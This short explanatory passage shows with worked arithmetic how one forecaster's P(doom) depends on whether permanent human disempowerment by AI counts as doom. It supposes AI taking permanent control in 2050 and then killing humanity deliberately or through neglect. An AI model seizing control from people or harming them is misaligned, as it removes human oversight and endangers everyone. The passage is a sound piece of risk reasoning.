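A person's P(doom) can be far higher than their estimate of extinction if they count disempowerment as doom. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance that people will permanently lose control to AI in 2050, and thinks humanity would then have a 0.1 percent chance of dying out each year, through deliberate killing or neglect. The chance of extinction after losing control would be 4.9 percent over the 50 years to 2100, so her overall estimate of extinction by then is 20% × 4.9%, or about 1 percent. Over a thousand years of AI rule, the chance would reach 63 percent, and her overall estimate would be about 13 percent. If she counts any permanent loss of control as doom, her P(doom) is 20 percent over either period.
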